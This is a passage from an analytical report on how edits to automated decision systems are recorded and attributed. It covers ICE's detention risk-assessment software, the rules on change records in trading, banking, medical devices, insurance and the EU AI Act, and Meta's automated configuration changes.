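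Other edits that month were more lenient. Illegal re-entry and petty larceny dropped from moderate to low severity. Living with immediate family now took three points off the flight score instead of one, and the software now recommended release for people with low danger and medium flight risk. According to Evans and Koulish, the intention was to recommend detention more often for people with a criminal record and release more often for people with local ties and no record.

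The February 2015 edit followed President Obama's public announcement in November 2014 of new enforcement priorities, which ranked people who had recently crossed the border high. *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (Koulish, 2017) notes that a 2010 ICE memo had already put recent illegal entrants in its second priority group. The 2015 edit changed the scoring so that unauthorized entry after January 1, 2014 added 14 points to the flight score, and nine points were enough for the high level.

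Before this edit, a woman who crossed the border in June 2014, had no criminal record and lived with her family could have scored minus three, and the program would have recommended her release. Afterwards she would have scored 13, a high flight risk, although she was no more likely to flee than before. The program would have left her case to a supervisor. At the same time, having a lawyer, a work permit or a pending application for benefits stopped counting in a person's favor, and previous escapes stopped counting against them.

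The same edit removed bond from the possible recommendations. The president had announced the priorities, but ICE did not tell the public that bond had been removed as a result. The rules again became more lenient in one respect, as ordinary traffic offenses no longer added points. Previously, two within five years could have been enough for a medium danger level.

### What officers did with the recommendations

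ICE's database records the program's version number for every case. Such a field, called a *version stamp*, lets researchers compare how staff responded to different versions. Koulish and Calvo (2019) used it in *The Human Factor* to study 1.4 million cases from 2012 to 2016, when ICE ran 19 versions of the program. Many of these versions differed little, and three were dated January 11, 12 and 13, 2014.

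Koulish and Calvo focused on two versions in use around presidential elections, 2.3 in 2012 and 6.3 in 2016. Under version 2.3, officers disagreed with the program in 32.6% of the cases it rated as a low danger to the public and in 17.8% of those it rated high. Under version 6.3, those figures fell to 20.3% and 1.7%.

The gap between low-danger and high-danger cases grew from 14.9 to 18.6 percentage points. Koulish and Calvo split this gap statistically into a part associated with measurable differences between the cases, such as flight risk and the office's workload, and an unexplained part. The unexplained part, which they call punitive bias, rose from 4.7 to 9.9 points. That label is stronger than the method can support, because the unexplained part also includes the effect of anything missing from the data, such as something an officer may have known about a person that no score captured.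 But it is hard to see why such facts would have mattered so much more by 2016.

Dissent also changed while the program stayed the same, rising under version 6.3 from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached. On September 26, 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Dissent in low-danger cases, which averaged 26% over the surrounding weeks, reached 43.5% the next day and 53.1% the day after. There were only about 115 such cases a day, so the exact figures are not very reliable. Still, outcomes here may well have changed without an edit, so it is risky to assume that the latest edit explains a change in outcomes.

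### Whose rule it was

On paper, the January 2014 edit is easy to attribute, and its change record is better than the insurer's ticket. Headquarters announced the edit in an email to field office directors, sent on behalf of an assistant director for law enforcement systems. ICE explained that it wanted the program to agree better with the agency's priorities and with what its staff were already deciding, and that it expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations".

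The reasons also make authorship hard to assign. In February 2013, supervisors were overriding a quarter of all recommendations. The most common overrides involved a group of people in fast-track deportation, for whom the program recommended bond and supervisors chose detention. The next most common involved drunk driving. Some field offices detained everyone with such a charge, while others set a standard bond of $25,000. In about 30% of drunk-driving cases, supervisors replaced a recommendation of bond with detention. The program's designers planned to check the drunk-driving scores against current policy and change them where necessary, rather than tell the offices to follow the program.

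Evans and Koulish conclude that the users were writing the rule. Their documents partly support this. ICE based the new scores on supervisors' past decisions to detain people with criminal records, not on evidence that people the program had rated low went on to commit crimes. Koulish and Calvo similarly say that users could "reverse engineer the risk system through dissent".

A supervisor in Baltimore who overrode a recommendation was deciding one case. The supervisor didn't choose the new score for drug possession, and probably didn't know that headquarters would use the override as a reason to change the score. Hundreds of these case decisions became a meta-decision only when someone at headquarters added them up and treated the disagreement as a fault in the program. Headquarters therefore made the edit in the ordinary sense, but the supervisors' overrides were a large part of the reason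 for it. A record with a single author field would have to leave out either headquarters or the supervisors.

The edit reduced overrides. Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention* cites a government review that put the rate at nearly 22% in the program's first year and 7.6% after the 2014 changes. Part of that fall could have occurred without supervisors agreeing with the program any more than before, because the edit changed which decisions counted as overrides. Before the edit, a supervisor who detained the person with the cocaine conviction was overriding a recommendation to release and had to explain why. Afterward, the program made no recommendation in that case, so the same decision was no longer an override.

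The president set the priorities, and ICE staff translated them into points. The staff also published an internal guide that listed each priority next to the recommendation it would normally produce. No one has shown that the president or his advisers asked for the end of bond recommendations in the February 2015 edit. Officials at a much lower level may have made that choice.

### The removal of release in June 2017

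On June 5, 2017, ICE removed release from the program's possible recommendations, leaving only detention and referral to a supervisor. ICE also changed the program so that it referred cases to supervisors two-thirds less often. From then on, the program recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

Because the change was sudden, *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) could measure its effect by comparing decisions shortly before and after that date, a method economists call regression discontinuity in time. The people ICE arrested, the officers and the political climate should have been much the same in late May and early June, so a sudden shift in decisions on that day probably came from the new version. Hausman found that actual releases, with or without bond, fell from about 10% of all decisions to about 5%.

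Officers could still release people, but they mostly followed the new version's recommendations. Hausman found that they rejected recommendations to detain only slightly more often than before, although the program now made far more of them. By contrast, when the program could still recommend release, officers had overridden that recommendation well over half the time. After the change, supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who chose release.

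ICE changed the flight scores and the list of recommendations together, so Hausman could not separate their effects. If managers gave their staff new instructions in the same week, the estimate would include the effect of those too. The estimate measures a jump around one date and does not show how many people ICE would have released in 2019 under the old version. It is still unusually good evidence about a software edit, because most edits don't come with a clear date, a version stamp and records of what every official then decided.

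### Why the New York figures fell further

Figures from a lawsuit over detention in New York show a much larger change. According to the complaint, as summarized in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, ICE's New York office released about 47% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 3% afterwards. These figures also come from Hausman, who analyzed the office's data for the plaintiffs while a doctoral student. *Declaration of David Hausman* (2020) gives the exact counts as 409 of 874 people released or given a bond before the change, and 12 of 322 after it.

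Both results can be right, because they cover different groups. The lawsuit's figure covers only people with low danger and low flight risk. They were a small minority in New York, and by 2017 they were the only people for whom the program could still recommend release, so losing that recommendation would affect them most. The estimated drop from 10% to 5% covers all decisions, including many about people whom ICE was very unlikely to release under either version.

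The complaint also compares unequal periods, the four and a half years before the edit and the two years after it. A great deal else happened in that time, and the yearly counts in the declaration show how much.

| Year | Low-risk people | Released or given bond | All people | Released or given bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56% | 5,159 | 40% |
| 2014 | 331 | 65% | 3,920 | 40% |
| 2015 | 124 | 24% | 1,926 | 8% |
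| 2016 | 113 | 42% | 1,524 | 6% |
| 2017 | 244 | 15% | 2,969 | 3% |
| 2018 | 163 | 3% | 3,288 | 1% |
| 2019 (to September) | 70 | 4% | 1,647 | 2% |

For New York as a whole, the collapse came in 2015, two years before the edit emphasized in the lawsuit. The program last proposed a bond there on February 13, 2015. Supervisors could still set one, but they did so only once in 2016. The February 2015 edit may not explain the whole fall, because the number of people in the data also halved that year, and the new priorities directed officers toward people with more serious records, whom ICE would have been more likely to hold anyway.

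Practice had also begun to change in the months before June 2017. President Trump took office in January, and in February his homeland security secretary told officers to stop distinguishing between high and low priorities. In *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, Koulish and Evans (2020) found that New York supervisors overrode about 15% of recommendations for people of low danger that February and almost 40% in May. The rate dropped in June, once there were no release recommendations left to override. Koulish and Evans believe that headquarters again learned from the overrides what to change. That is possible, but the new administration's policy may equally have caused both the overrides and the edit.

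After the change, supervisors still decided most low-risk cases in New York. In 2018 and the first nine months of 2019, the program referred 206 of the 233 low-risk people there to a supervisor without making a recommendation. The Intercept (2020) reports that the office departed from the program less than 1% of the time after the change, but in these referred cases there was no recommendation to depart from. ICE released or gave bond to only eight of the 233, so supervisors must have chosen detention in at least 198 of the referred cases. The edit had removed a default in favor of release and the duty to explain a departure from it.

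That fits the plaintiffs' claim that the New York office had its own policy in addition to the software change. ICE denied this. *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (Hellerstein, 2020) recounts that a deputy director of the office said officers considered every person individually, and noted that 2,108 of its 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending charges. These arrest numbers may help explain the high overall detention rate, but they do little to explain the figures for people whom ICE's own program had rated low on both scales.

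In March 2020, Judge Hellerstein found it likely that the policy existed and ordered the office to return to individual assessments. According to the Clearinghouse, the government conceded that such a policy would be inconsistent with immigration law, at least without notice-and-comment rule-making. The Arkansas department had lost on much the same point. But the New York order addressed how the office made decisions and did not depend on who had edited the program.

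### How outsiders learned of the edits

The people affected could not have discovered the edits from their own files. The Intercept reports that ICE gave them a basic form with its decision to detain them, but not their risk levels or the program's recommendation. Evans and Koulish add that immigration judges did not see the results either.

Researchers began asking for records while the program was still a pilot. ICE released several hundred printed summaries of individual cases under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. The summaries showed each person's risk levels but not how the program had calculated them. Noferi and Koulish (2015) based the first detailed study, *The Immigration Detention Risk Assessment*, on material of this kind.

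In late 2014 Evans, Koulish and three colleagues asked the government for the scoring rules. It answered that it had "no records responsive" to the request, although it had described the program to Congress. The researchers sued with free help from a law firm and signed a settlement on January 19, 2017, the day before the change of administration. They eventually received more than 1,700 pages, including the points for every factor and the dates when those points changed. They had also asked for the evidence behind the choice of factors and weights, but nothing they received explained that choice.

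The settlement data ended before June 2017, so they did not show ICE's removal of the release option, which Reuters reported a year later, in June 2018. Above the Law, a legal news site, cited the Reuters report's finding that the number of people without a criminal record whom ICE took into detention had tripled to more than 43,000 in 2017. The change cannot account for all of that increase, because arrests of such people were also rising and ICE made the change nearly halfway through the year.

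The following month the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) requested the New York data, and in December 2018 it sued to get them. Hausman, who had been a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union until 2019, analyzed these records, which revealed the dates of both the 2015 and the 2017 edits in New York. Nearly everything known about the program therefore comes from ICE's own records, by way of people who were suing the agency or had sued it. Their interpretations deserve some caution, but the scoring tables and counts require much less.

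All of this work depended on version stamps, which ICE had kept from the beginning. People outside the agency couldn't use them until a court case or a settlement made them available.

### Detention in New York since 2025

The New York case was settled in 2022. The settlement required ICE to give each person it covered a fair chance of release or bond. In March 2025 the plaintiffs' lawyers went back to court. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, an account by one of the organizations that brought the case, says ICE's own data showed that the no-release policy was still in operation. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) gives the lawyers' figures of one release and no bonds from January 2024 to February 2025.

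The judge agreed that ICE was not complying. Newsday reports the finding that only 0.8% of cases between March 2022 and February 2025 ended in release and 0.4% in a bond. The total, 1.2%, is slightly below the 1.4% of people whom the office released or gave bond in 2018. A different president was in office for most of the later period, so the practice had outlasted the administration whose edit began or at least formalized it.

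Much less is known about the program itself. The figures from the court case show what ICE decided, but not which version of the program its officers now use or whether it can again recommend release. The program may also matter less than it did. In *Matter of Yajure Hurtado* (2025), the Board of Immigration Appeals held that people who had entered the country without inspection were not eligible for bond, a reading of the law that many federal judges rejected. Where ICE follows that reading, a low score can no longer help a person get released.

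## Laws that require a record of who changed a system, 2011 to 2026

Researchers who studied ICE's detention program could see which version had handled each case, but they had to work out from emails and memos who had wanted the edits. A regulator investigating automated trading in the EU should find this easier, because since January 2018 firms that trade by computer have had to record who made each material change to their trading software and who approved it.

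Regulators of banks, medical devices, insurance and AI have also made rules about system changes, each for its own purposes. For anyone tracing a meta-decision, it matters whether the record names a person, whether someone must count the affected cases, and whether the rules cover changes the organization considers minor.

### Who changed the trading software

In late July 2012 Knight Capital, a large American broker, installed new code on seven of the eight servers that routed its customers' orders. A technician missed the eighth, which still held an old, unused function. When the market opened on August 1, new orders triggered that function. Knight sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the installation.

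Article 5(7) of the EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016), now numbered 2017/589, requires a firm to keep records of any material change to the software it uses for algorithmic trading. The records must allow the firm to determine when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it consisted of.

Under Article 11, a person designated by senior management must review any proposed material change before it goes into production. Larger changes require a more thorough review. The firm must also tell the traders in charge, the compliance staff and the risk managers about any change to what its systems do, material or not.

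A firm could comply with Article 5(7) without recording the name an investigator needs. The "person that has made the change" might be the programmer who wrote the code or the technician who installed it. At Knight the mistake was in the installation, so the programmer's name would have helped little. The article also does not require a reason for the change or an estimate of how many trades it will affect.

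### From a trade to a person

A companion regulation, 2017/590, covers the reports that firms send to regulators about completed trades. Britain kept the rules when it left the EU, and the handbook of the FCA, the UK's markets regulator, sets out Article 8 under the title *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. Under that article, when a firm trades for itself, or for a client who has left the choice of investments to it, the firm must identify in field 57 of the report the person or algorithm that made the investment decision.

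If several people made the decision together, the firm uses criteria it set beforehand to name the person with primary responsibility. This is a practical way to handle cases like ICE's 2014 edit, where headquarters and the field supervisors both contributed to the new scores, though the other contributors go unnamed.

The firm must give each algorithm a designation unique to one set of code or one trading strategy. It must use that designation consistently and never give it to another algorithm.

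Suppose a regulator is looking into a purchase of 40,000 shares at 10:14 on March 12. Field 57 identifies the algorithm as A-172. The regulator asks the firm for that algorithm's change records and finds the last material change before the trade, which went live on March 9. An analyst had raised the highest price the algorithm would pay, and the head of the trading desk had approved the change. The regulator has now traced the trade to two people through records that nobody designed to work together.

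This route may fail. Article 8 lets a firm keep the same designation from one version to the next, so the regulator has to match the trade to a version by date. That is difficult if the firm runs two versions at once or changes the software twice in a day. Neither article requires the firm to put A-172 in its change records.

A designation such as A-172 also narrows the search very little if it covers half of what the firm does. According to Linklaters' *ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, the EU's rules do not define what distinguishes one trading strategy from another, and firms interpret the term differently. Some treat trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands.

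The two regulations also differ on who can be recorded as responsible. Under Field 57, a firm can record an algorithm as the maker of an investment decision, but Article 5(7) provides only for persons who make or approve a change. A firm whose software adjusts its own parameters would have to decide whose name to enter.

Neither record contains a count of affected trades. A regulator could count the trades that A-172 made after March 9, but many of them would have happened under the old version too.

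The EU has kept the reporting rule and in 2025 extended its principle to crypto-asset firms. A recital reproduced by Springlex (2025) explains that people can manipulate markets through algorithms, so the records should identify whoever or whatever made the decision. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, then reviewed the cost of trade reporting. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) lists optional fields that supervisors should no longer prioritize, such as the option type and the short-selling indicator, but field 57 is not among them. ESMA also wants to keep requiring firms to hold their records for five years. It has not yet decided which fields a planned single reporting system will contain, so field 57 could still be dropped.

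### Model guidance for American banks

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published guidance known as SR 11-7. It covered *model risk*, the danger that a bank loses money or makes poor decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The guidance recommended that banks keep an inventory of their models, listing when each was last updated and who was responsible for developing and validating it. It also said that only approved people should change a model's code, and that every change should be recorded in a log that auditors could check.

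SR 11-7 therefore set no minimum size for the changes to be logged, but it called for a new validation by people independent of the developers only when a change was material. It also treated a high rate of overrides as often a sign that a model needed revision. ICE rewrote its scores for much the same reason.

The agencies replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models that banks use against money laundering, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

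The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is shorter and looser. It still recommends clear roles, including identified individuals for the main stages of a model's life. It describes an inventory with enough information to understand the risks, but no longer lists names or the date of the last update among the inventory's contents. It also drops the passage on logging every code change. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices.

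Many banks will probably keep their change logs because they have other reasons to, including the Sarbanes-Oxley rules for systems that feed their accounts. But an examiner who finds a credit model with no change history can no longer cite a sentence in the model guidance calling for one.

The new guidance also excludes two kinds of system that can decide many cases. The first is rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. The guidance applies when a bank retrains its credit model, but probably not when it adds a fixed rule to refuse anyone with less than six months at their current address. The second is generative AI and AI agents, which are excluded because they are new and changing quickly. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies would soon ask for public comment on how banks use these AI systems.

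The closest thing to a count of cases is *model exposure*, meaning how much a bank's decisions depend on a model. A bank can measure it by the size of the loan portfolio, but that figure describes the whole model, so it would be the same whether an edit changed ten decisions or 10,000.

### Medical software that can change within a plan

In December 2022, Congress confirmed that the FDA can authorize a change before a company makes it. A company applying to sell AI-based medical software can include a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

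The plan for a hypothetical program that flags suspected strokes on brain scans might allow the company to retrain it every year on scans from new hospitals, provided that it still finds at least 92% of strokes and that false alarms stay below 10%. By the third year, the retrained version could be flagging rather different patients from those the original flagged, and no FDA official would have reviewed it.

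ITIL's standard changes are also approved in advance, but the insurer's board would have put no limit on the threshold itself. The stroke plan limits the results, so the FDA has at least decided how many missed strokes it will tolerate.

The plan does not have to name whoever later retrains the program, and it does not include the number of patients whose results would differ. The company's own files are more likely to contain names, because the FDA's quality rules require device makers to review and approve design changes and keep records of them. If a change is not covered by a plan, the company needs a new FDA clearance only if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For lesser changes, the FDA expects the company to write down why it did not apply for clearance.

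### Rate filings that count policyholders

Most American states require car and home insurers to file any rate change with the state insurance department. Some states require the filing before the insurer uses the new rates, and others require it shortly afterwards. The standard electronic filing system has fields for the average, largest and smallest change in premium, and for the number of policyholders affected.

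These figures are more informative together than separately. For example, a filing might report an average change of 0.0%, a range from −18% to +24%, and 60,000 policyholders. The average alone would suggest that nothing had happened. The range and the count show that the insurer has moved costs from some customers to others, but not how many will pay more.

An insurer can count how many customers a rate change will affect because it has a list of current customers and can price each policy under the old and new rates. Many states publish the filings, so customers and journalists can read them too. It is hard to find another field where organizations routinely tell the public how many people a formula change will affect.

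The filings identify the company and the person who prepared or submitted them, who may be a compliance analyst or an outside consultant. They need not name the executive who decided to charge older drivers more.

Insurers generally have to file even small changes, since state laws tend to cover every modification of a rating plan. How closely the state reviews them varies. Under *flex rating*, an insurer can change its average rate within a band, perhaps 7% over twelve months, without waiting for approval, but it still files the change.

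These requirements cover only settings that affect prices. An American insurer that lowered its threshold for paying claims from 0.90 to 0.85 would not report the change in a rate filing, because it affects how the company handles claims rather than what it charges.

### Canada's questions about change logs

In 2019, Canada's Treasury Board introduced the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that federal departments must complete before using an automated system to make or support decisions about people or businesses. The answers place the system in one of four impact levels, which determines the safeguards, such as outside review or a human decision-maker.

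Three questions directly concern change records: whether the department will keep a log of all changes to the model and the system, whether the audit trail identifies precisely which version supported each decision, and whether it shows who the authorized decision-maker is.

But these are questions about mitigation, and a "yes" earns points. If a department earns at least 80% of the available points, the questionnaire reduces the system's risk score by 15%, which may put the system in a lower level. A department that answers "no" to the question about the log doesn't earn those points but can still go ahead. The answers are also promises, because staff normally give them before the system is running.

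The question about the log covers "all" changes, which is broader than the EU's trading rule. It doesn't cover whether the log will name who made each change or state how many people the change affects. Departments have to publish their completed assessments and update them when a system's functions or scope change, so the public may learn that a log exists but won't see its entries.

### Logs and modifications under the EU's AI Act

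The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on *high-risk* systems. Some are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices, and others perform listed tasks, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits. *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, from the law firm CMS, notes that the list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance but not trading. Claims handling isn't on the list either, so these duties probably wouldn't apply to the insurer's auto-pay model.

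Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and possible "substantial modifications", and monitor how the system is working. The article prescribes minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who checked a match, but need not identify whoever set the score at which the software reports a match.

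The Act's rules on technical documentation come closer to naming people. The *provider*, the company that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name, must describe the relevant changes it makes over the system's lifetime. The responsible persons must date and sign the test reports. An investigator could therefore learn who vouched for the tests, but someone else may have chosen the new threshold.

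Article 43(4) of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. A conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that a system meets the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change made after the system has gone on the market that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment, and that affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider planned and documented from the start do not count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change plans, except that for most of the listed uses the provider carries out the assessment itself.

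Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, whoever substantially modifies a system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. For example, a German bank might buy a credit-scoring system and retrain it on its own customers' data, which the vendor had not foreseen and which makes the system less accurate for young applicants. If this is a substantial modification, the bank becomes the provider of the modified system. The vendor is no longer its provider but must normally cooperate and supply information. If the bank only moves the cut-off score within a range that the vendor had tested and documented, the vendor probably remains the provider.

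This determines which company is responsible, which may be all a court needs, but it doesn't establish who inside the bank ordered the retraining. Responsibility also moves only if someone recognizes the edit as substantial, and the bank has little incentive to do so.

### When the AI Act's duties begin

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, postponed most of these duties. Articles 12 and 25 now apply from December 2, 2027 (originally August 2026) to systems that perform the listed tasks, and from August 2, 2028 (originally August 2027) to those in regulated products. The conformity-assessment rules in Article 43 kept their date of August 2, 2026, but they have little practical effect until there are requirements to assess.

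The amendments also added fines for companies that break Article 25's duties to cooperate and share information. For AI in regulated products, the European Commission can limit some of the Act's duties, including those on logs and on transfers of responsibility, where other EU law protects people equally well.

A provider that put a high-risk system on the market before the duties start can keep selling the same model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design has not changed significantly. A private company that sells credit-scoring software therefore has a strong reason to call its next edit minor, because a significant one would make all the duties apply.

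The Act also excludes software that only applies rules written by people, much as the American bank guidance does. Most edits in a business rules engine would therefore fall outside both. ICE's program, which added up points from a table that officials had written, would arguably fall outside both as well.

### Where the rules stop

| Rules | Do they name a person? | Do they count affected cases? | Do they reach small changes? |
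|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading regulations | Yes, whoever made and approved the change | No | Notice to staff only; the record covers material changes |
| US bank guidance, 2011 | Yes, the people responsible for each model | No | Yes, in the log of code changes |
| US bank guidance, 2026 | Roles for each model, not each change | No, only the model's overall exposure | No log of changes mentioned |
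| FDA change plans | Not in the plan; approvals are in company files | No | Yes, within the plan or in company files |
| US rate filings | Whoever prepared the filing | Yes, policyholders | Yes, for rates |
| Canada's questionnaire | Asks about the authorized decision-maker | No | Asks about a log of all changes |
| EU AI Act | The company, and whoever signed the tests | No | Partly, in the technical documentation |

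Laws limit review to "material" or "substantial" changes mainly because review takes so much time. A trading firm that recalibrated 300 algorithms on each of about 250 trading days a year would make 75,000 changes. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 12,500 hours, the full-time work of about seven people. Reviewers who had to sign 300 changes a day would soon stop reading them, and DORA's survey found no evidence that formal approval prevented failures even in ordinary software teams. If the AI Act required a new conformity assessment for every correction, it would encourage providers to leave errors uncorrected.

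These are good arguments for limiting review but much weaker ones for limiting the record, since version-control software already saves who changed a file and when, with almost no extra work. The 2011 bank guidance and the rate-filing laws call for a record of every change and close scrutiny of the larger ones. Article 5(7) makes no such distinction, so a trading firm can lawfully keep no record of a change it considers immaterial.

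Much then depends on what "material" means. ESMA (2026) tried to make the practice more consistent with a non-binding briefing for national supervisors. The briefing, reproduced in RegAlert's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), treats a change as material if it could affect an algorithm's behaviour, risk or compliance with the rules. Its examples of changes that may call for new tests include retraining a machine-learning component, replacing a data feed and changing the thresholds in risk controls. Read literally, the briefing's definition covers nearly every change that has any effect, so the firm with 75,000 changes a year would have to treat most of them as material. In practice, firms will continue to decide which changes count.

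ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. The insurer could lower its threshold from 0.90 to 0.85 in five monthly steps of 0.01, each sending another 16,000 claims a year straight to payment. If it reviewed only edits that affect more than 20,000 claims, it would review none of the five, although together they affect 80,000.

The combined effect of small edits can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. For the person with the old cocaine conviction, ICE's two scoring edits of January 2014 had an effect together, but a reviewer who assessed each edit separately would have found none.

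A better test would compare each proposed edit with the last version someone reviewed, instead of the version just before it. The insurer's second step, to 0.88, would then count as a change affecting 32,000 claims and go to a reviewer. The yearly band in flex rating works in much the same way when a state adds successive rate increases together. But the insurer can apply this test only if it counts the affected claims at every step, and rate filings are the only records in the table that must include such a number.

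## Changes made by automation tools and AI agents, 2015 to 2026

A trading firm that makes 75,000 recalibrations a year would probably have a program calculate and install the new values rather than have people type them in. Large internet companies have worked this way for more than a decade, and Facebook's engineers have described their system in unusual detail.

### From an edit to every server

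By 2015, engineers at Facebook (now Meta) were changing the site's configuration thousands of times a day. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (Tang et al., 2015) described the tool they used, Configerator. An engineer wrote a short program, which Configerator compiled into a data file for the servers to read. During compilation, validators checked for values that developers had ruled out. A colleague then reviewed the edit like code. Edits that affected the public site also went through automatic tests in a sandbox, isolated from real users.

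The last safeguard is a *canary*, a trial of the new settings on some of the servers that handle real users. A file called a canary spec describes the stages of the trial, which might start with 20 servers and move on to a cluster of several thousand. The file also lists measurements that must stay within limits. For example, the click rate of users on the new settings should not be much lower than that of other users. In 2015 the trial took about ten minutes, and Configerator then took about 15 seconds to save the change and send it to hundreds of thousands of servers around the world.

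People and software tools wrote some data files, called *raw configs*, directly instead of generating them from programs. Tools made about 89% of raw config updates, according to Continuous Delivery 2.0's *Facebook Configuration Management*, a summary of the paper's statistics.

The tools' share of all updates was probably much lower. Three-quarters of the files were compiled configs, which changed 16 times on average over their lifetimes, compared with 44 times for raw configs. If those averages hold, raw configs received a little under half of all updates, and automated edits to raw configs made up roughly two-fifths of the total. This estimate is rough because tools may also have edited some of the programs behind the compiled files.

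Most of the automated edits that Tang and colleagues describe were operational, such as moving traffic between regions or testing how much load a group of servers could take. These edits decide which machine handles a request, and users should rarely notice them, although in an emergency an edit could switch off features that used a lot of computing power. Other configuration changes could alter what people got by determining who saw a new feature, which version of an experiment each user received and which machine-learning model was in use. A related tool, Gatekeeper, could select users by country, device or number of friends. The 89% figure does not separate these uses from the operational ones, so it doesn't measure how often software made choices about people.

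### Meta's system in 2025 and 2026

The number of changes has since grown greatly. *Meta's Hyperscale Infrastructure* (Tang, 2025) reports more than 100,000 live configuration changes a day. Automation tools make some of them, for example to balance load, and colleagues review the manual ones before they take effect. In *Configurations* (2026), a Meta podcast with two of the company's engineers, Joe Romano estimates that people and automation together make thousands or tens of thousands of changes an hour, though this may include code changes. His colleague Ishwari Aghav says that AI is causing a multifold increase in the number of changes.

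Meta now tests changes in two ways. A short canary runs on test servers for 10 to 15 minutes and in one region for another 10 minutes. A progressive rollout takes a couple of hours on average and tests at least a few hundred changes together. When a batch failed, staff used to need eight to ten hours to find the change responsible. An AI system now picks the five changes most likely to be responsible, and staff test those first.

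Engineers have also begun to use language models to write and edit canary specs, so a model can help set the tests that later changes have to pass. Romano would like agents to manage these specs entirely. Aghav says Meta is looking at ways to fast-track automated changes, because their risk can be more predictable than that of changes people write.

Fast-tracking makes sense for a tool that has moved traffic between regions a million times, but less so for one that changes which users get a feature, because a predictable risk of outages is little guide to the effect on those users. Meta has a language model that predicts how likely a code change is to cause a production incident. During a major partner event in 2024, the code model allowed engineers to release more than 10,000 changes that an earlier freeze would have held back. Meta is building similar models for configuration. Such a model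 would probably rate the insurer's "low risk" ticket as low risk too, for the same reason that a person did.

### What a trial rollout can miss

*MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's system for changing settings in its phone apps. Developers change more than 2,700 parameter values on an average workday. In one month the system ran 81,014 trials, called canaries, and caught 15 bugs. All 15 had passed a small first trial and showed up only in a four-hour second trial that covered half of the users. One of them had caused about 3,000 crashes.

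That second trial mainly monitors measures such as crashes, so an edit that leaves the app running normally can pass. In 2016 a developer mistakenly changed the maximum number of comments to load from 25 to 0, and users saw no comments. It took more than a day for most phones to pick up the correction. A measure of how often people read comments would probably reveal such a mistake. But if the developer had deliberately chosen 10, the app would have worked as intended, and many users would have seen fewer comments.

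If the insurer tried its 0.85 threshold on 1% of claims, the trial would be a success by the usual measures. The software would not crash, and the average claim would take less time because fewer claims would wait for a handler.

Averages can also hide a change in who benefits. Suppose the insurer tries a new model on 10,000 claims, 8,000 from homeowners and 2,000 from renters. The old model would have paid 70% of each group's claims automatically, or 7,000 claims. The new one pays 75% of the homeowners' claims and 50% of the renters', which is again 7,000. The new model would pass a test that requires the overall share to stay at 70%, although 400 fewer renters get paid without a wait.

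The insurer could test each group separately, but each added test raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 groups and an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, a harmless change would pass every test only about 36% of the time. Meta has the same difficulty with its technical checks. In @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a Meta engineer gives a hypothetical case in which a harmless change passes six checks 23% of the time, and skipping the least reliable check raises this to 76%. Meta built a service that finds and skips unreliable checks. The engineer knows of one large incident since then that a skipped check might have caught.

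Some effects also take longer to appear than any trial lasts. A review of Facebook's system, also titled *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (2016), raises the question of how a canary would catch errors that develop slowly or appear in another application. For example, a complaint about a wrongly delayed insurance claim may arrive weeks later. Someone at the insurer also has to decide whether renters ought to wait longer, which even a perfect measurement could not settle.

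### Changes that nobody writes

In the examples so far, a person usually chose the new value, even if software installed it. In other systems, no person chooses it.

The simplest case is *scheduled retraining*. Every Sunday night, a program retrains the insurer's scoring model on the latest 12 months of claims. Some claims may then fall on the other side of the threshold. Nobody has edited the threshold or the training program, so the code repository may contain no new commit. The only record may be a log line with the name of the scheduled job.

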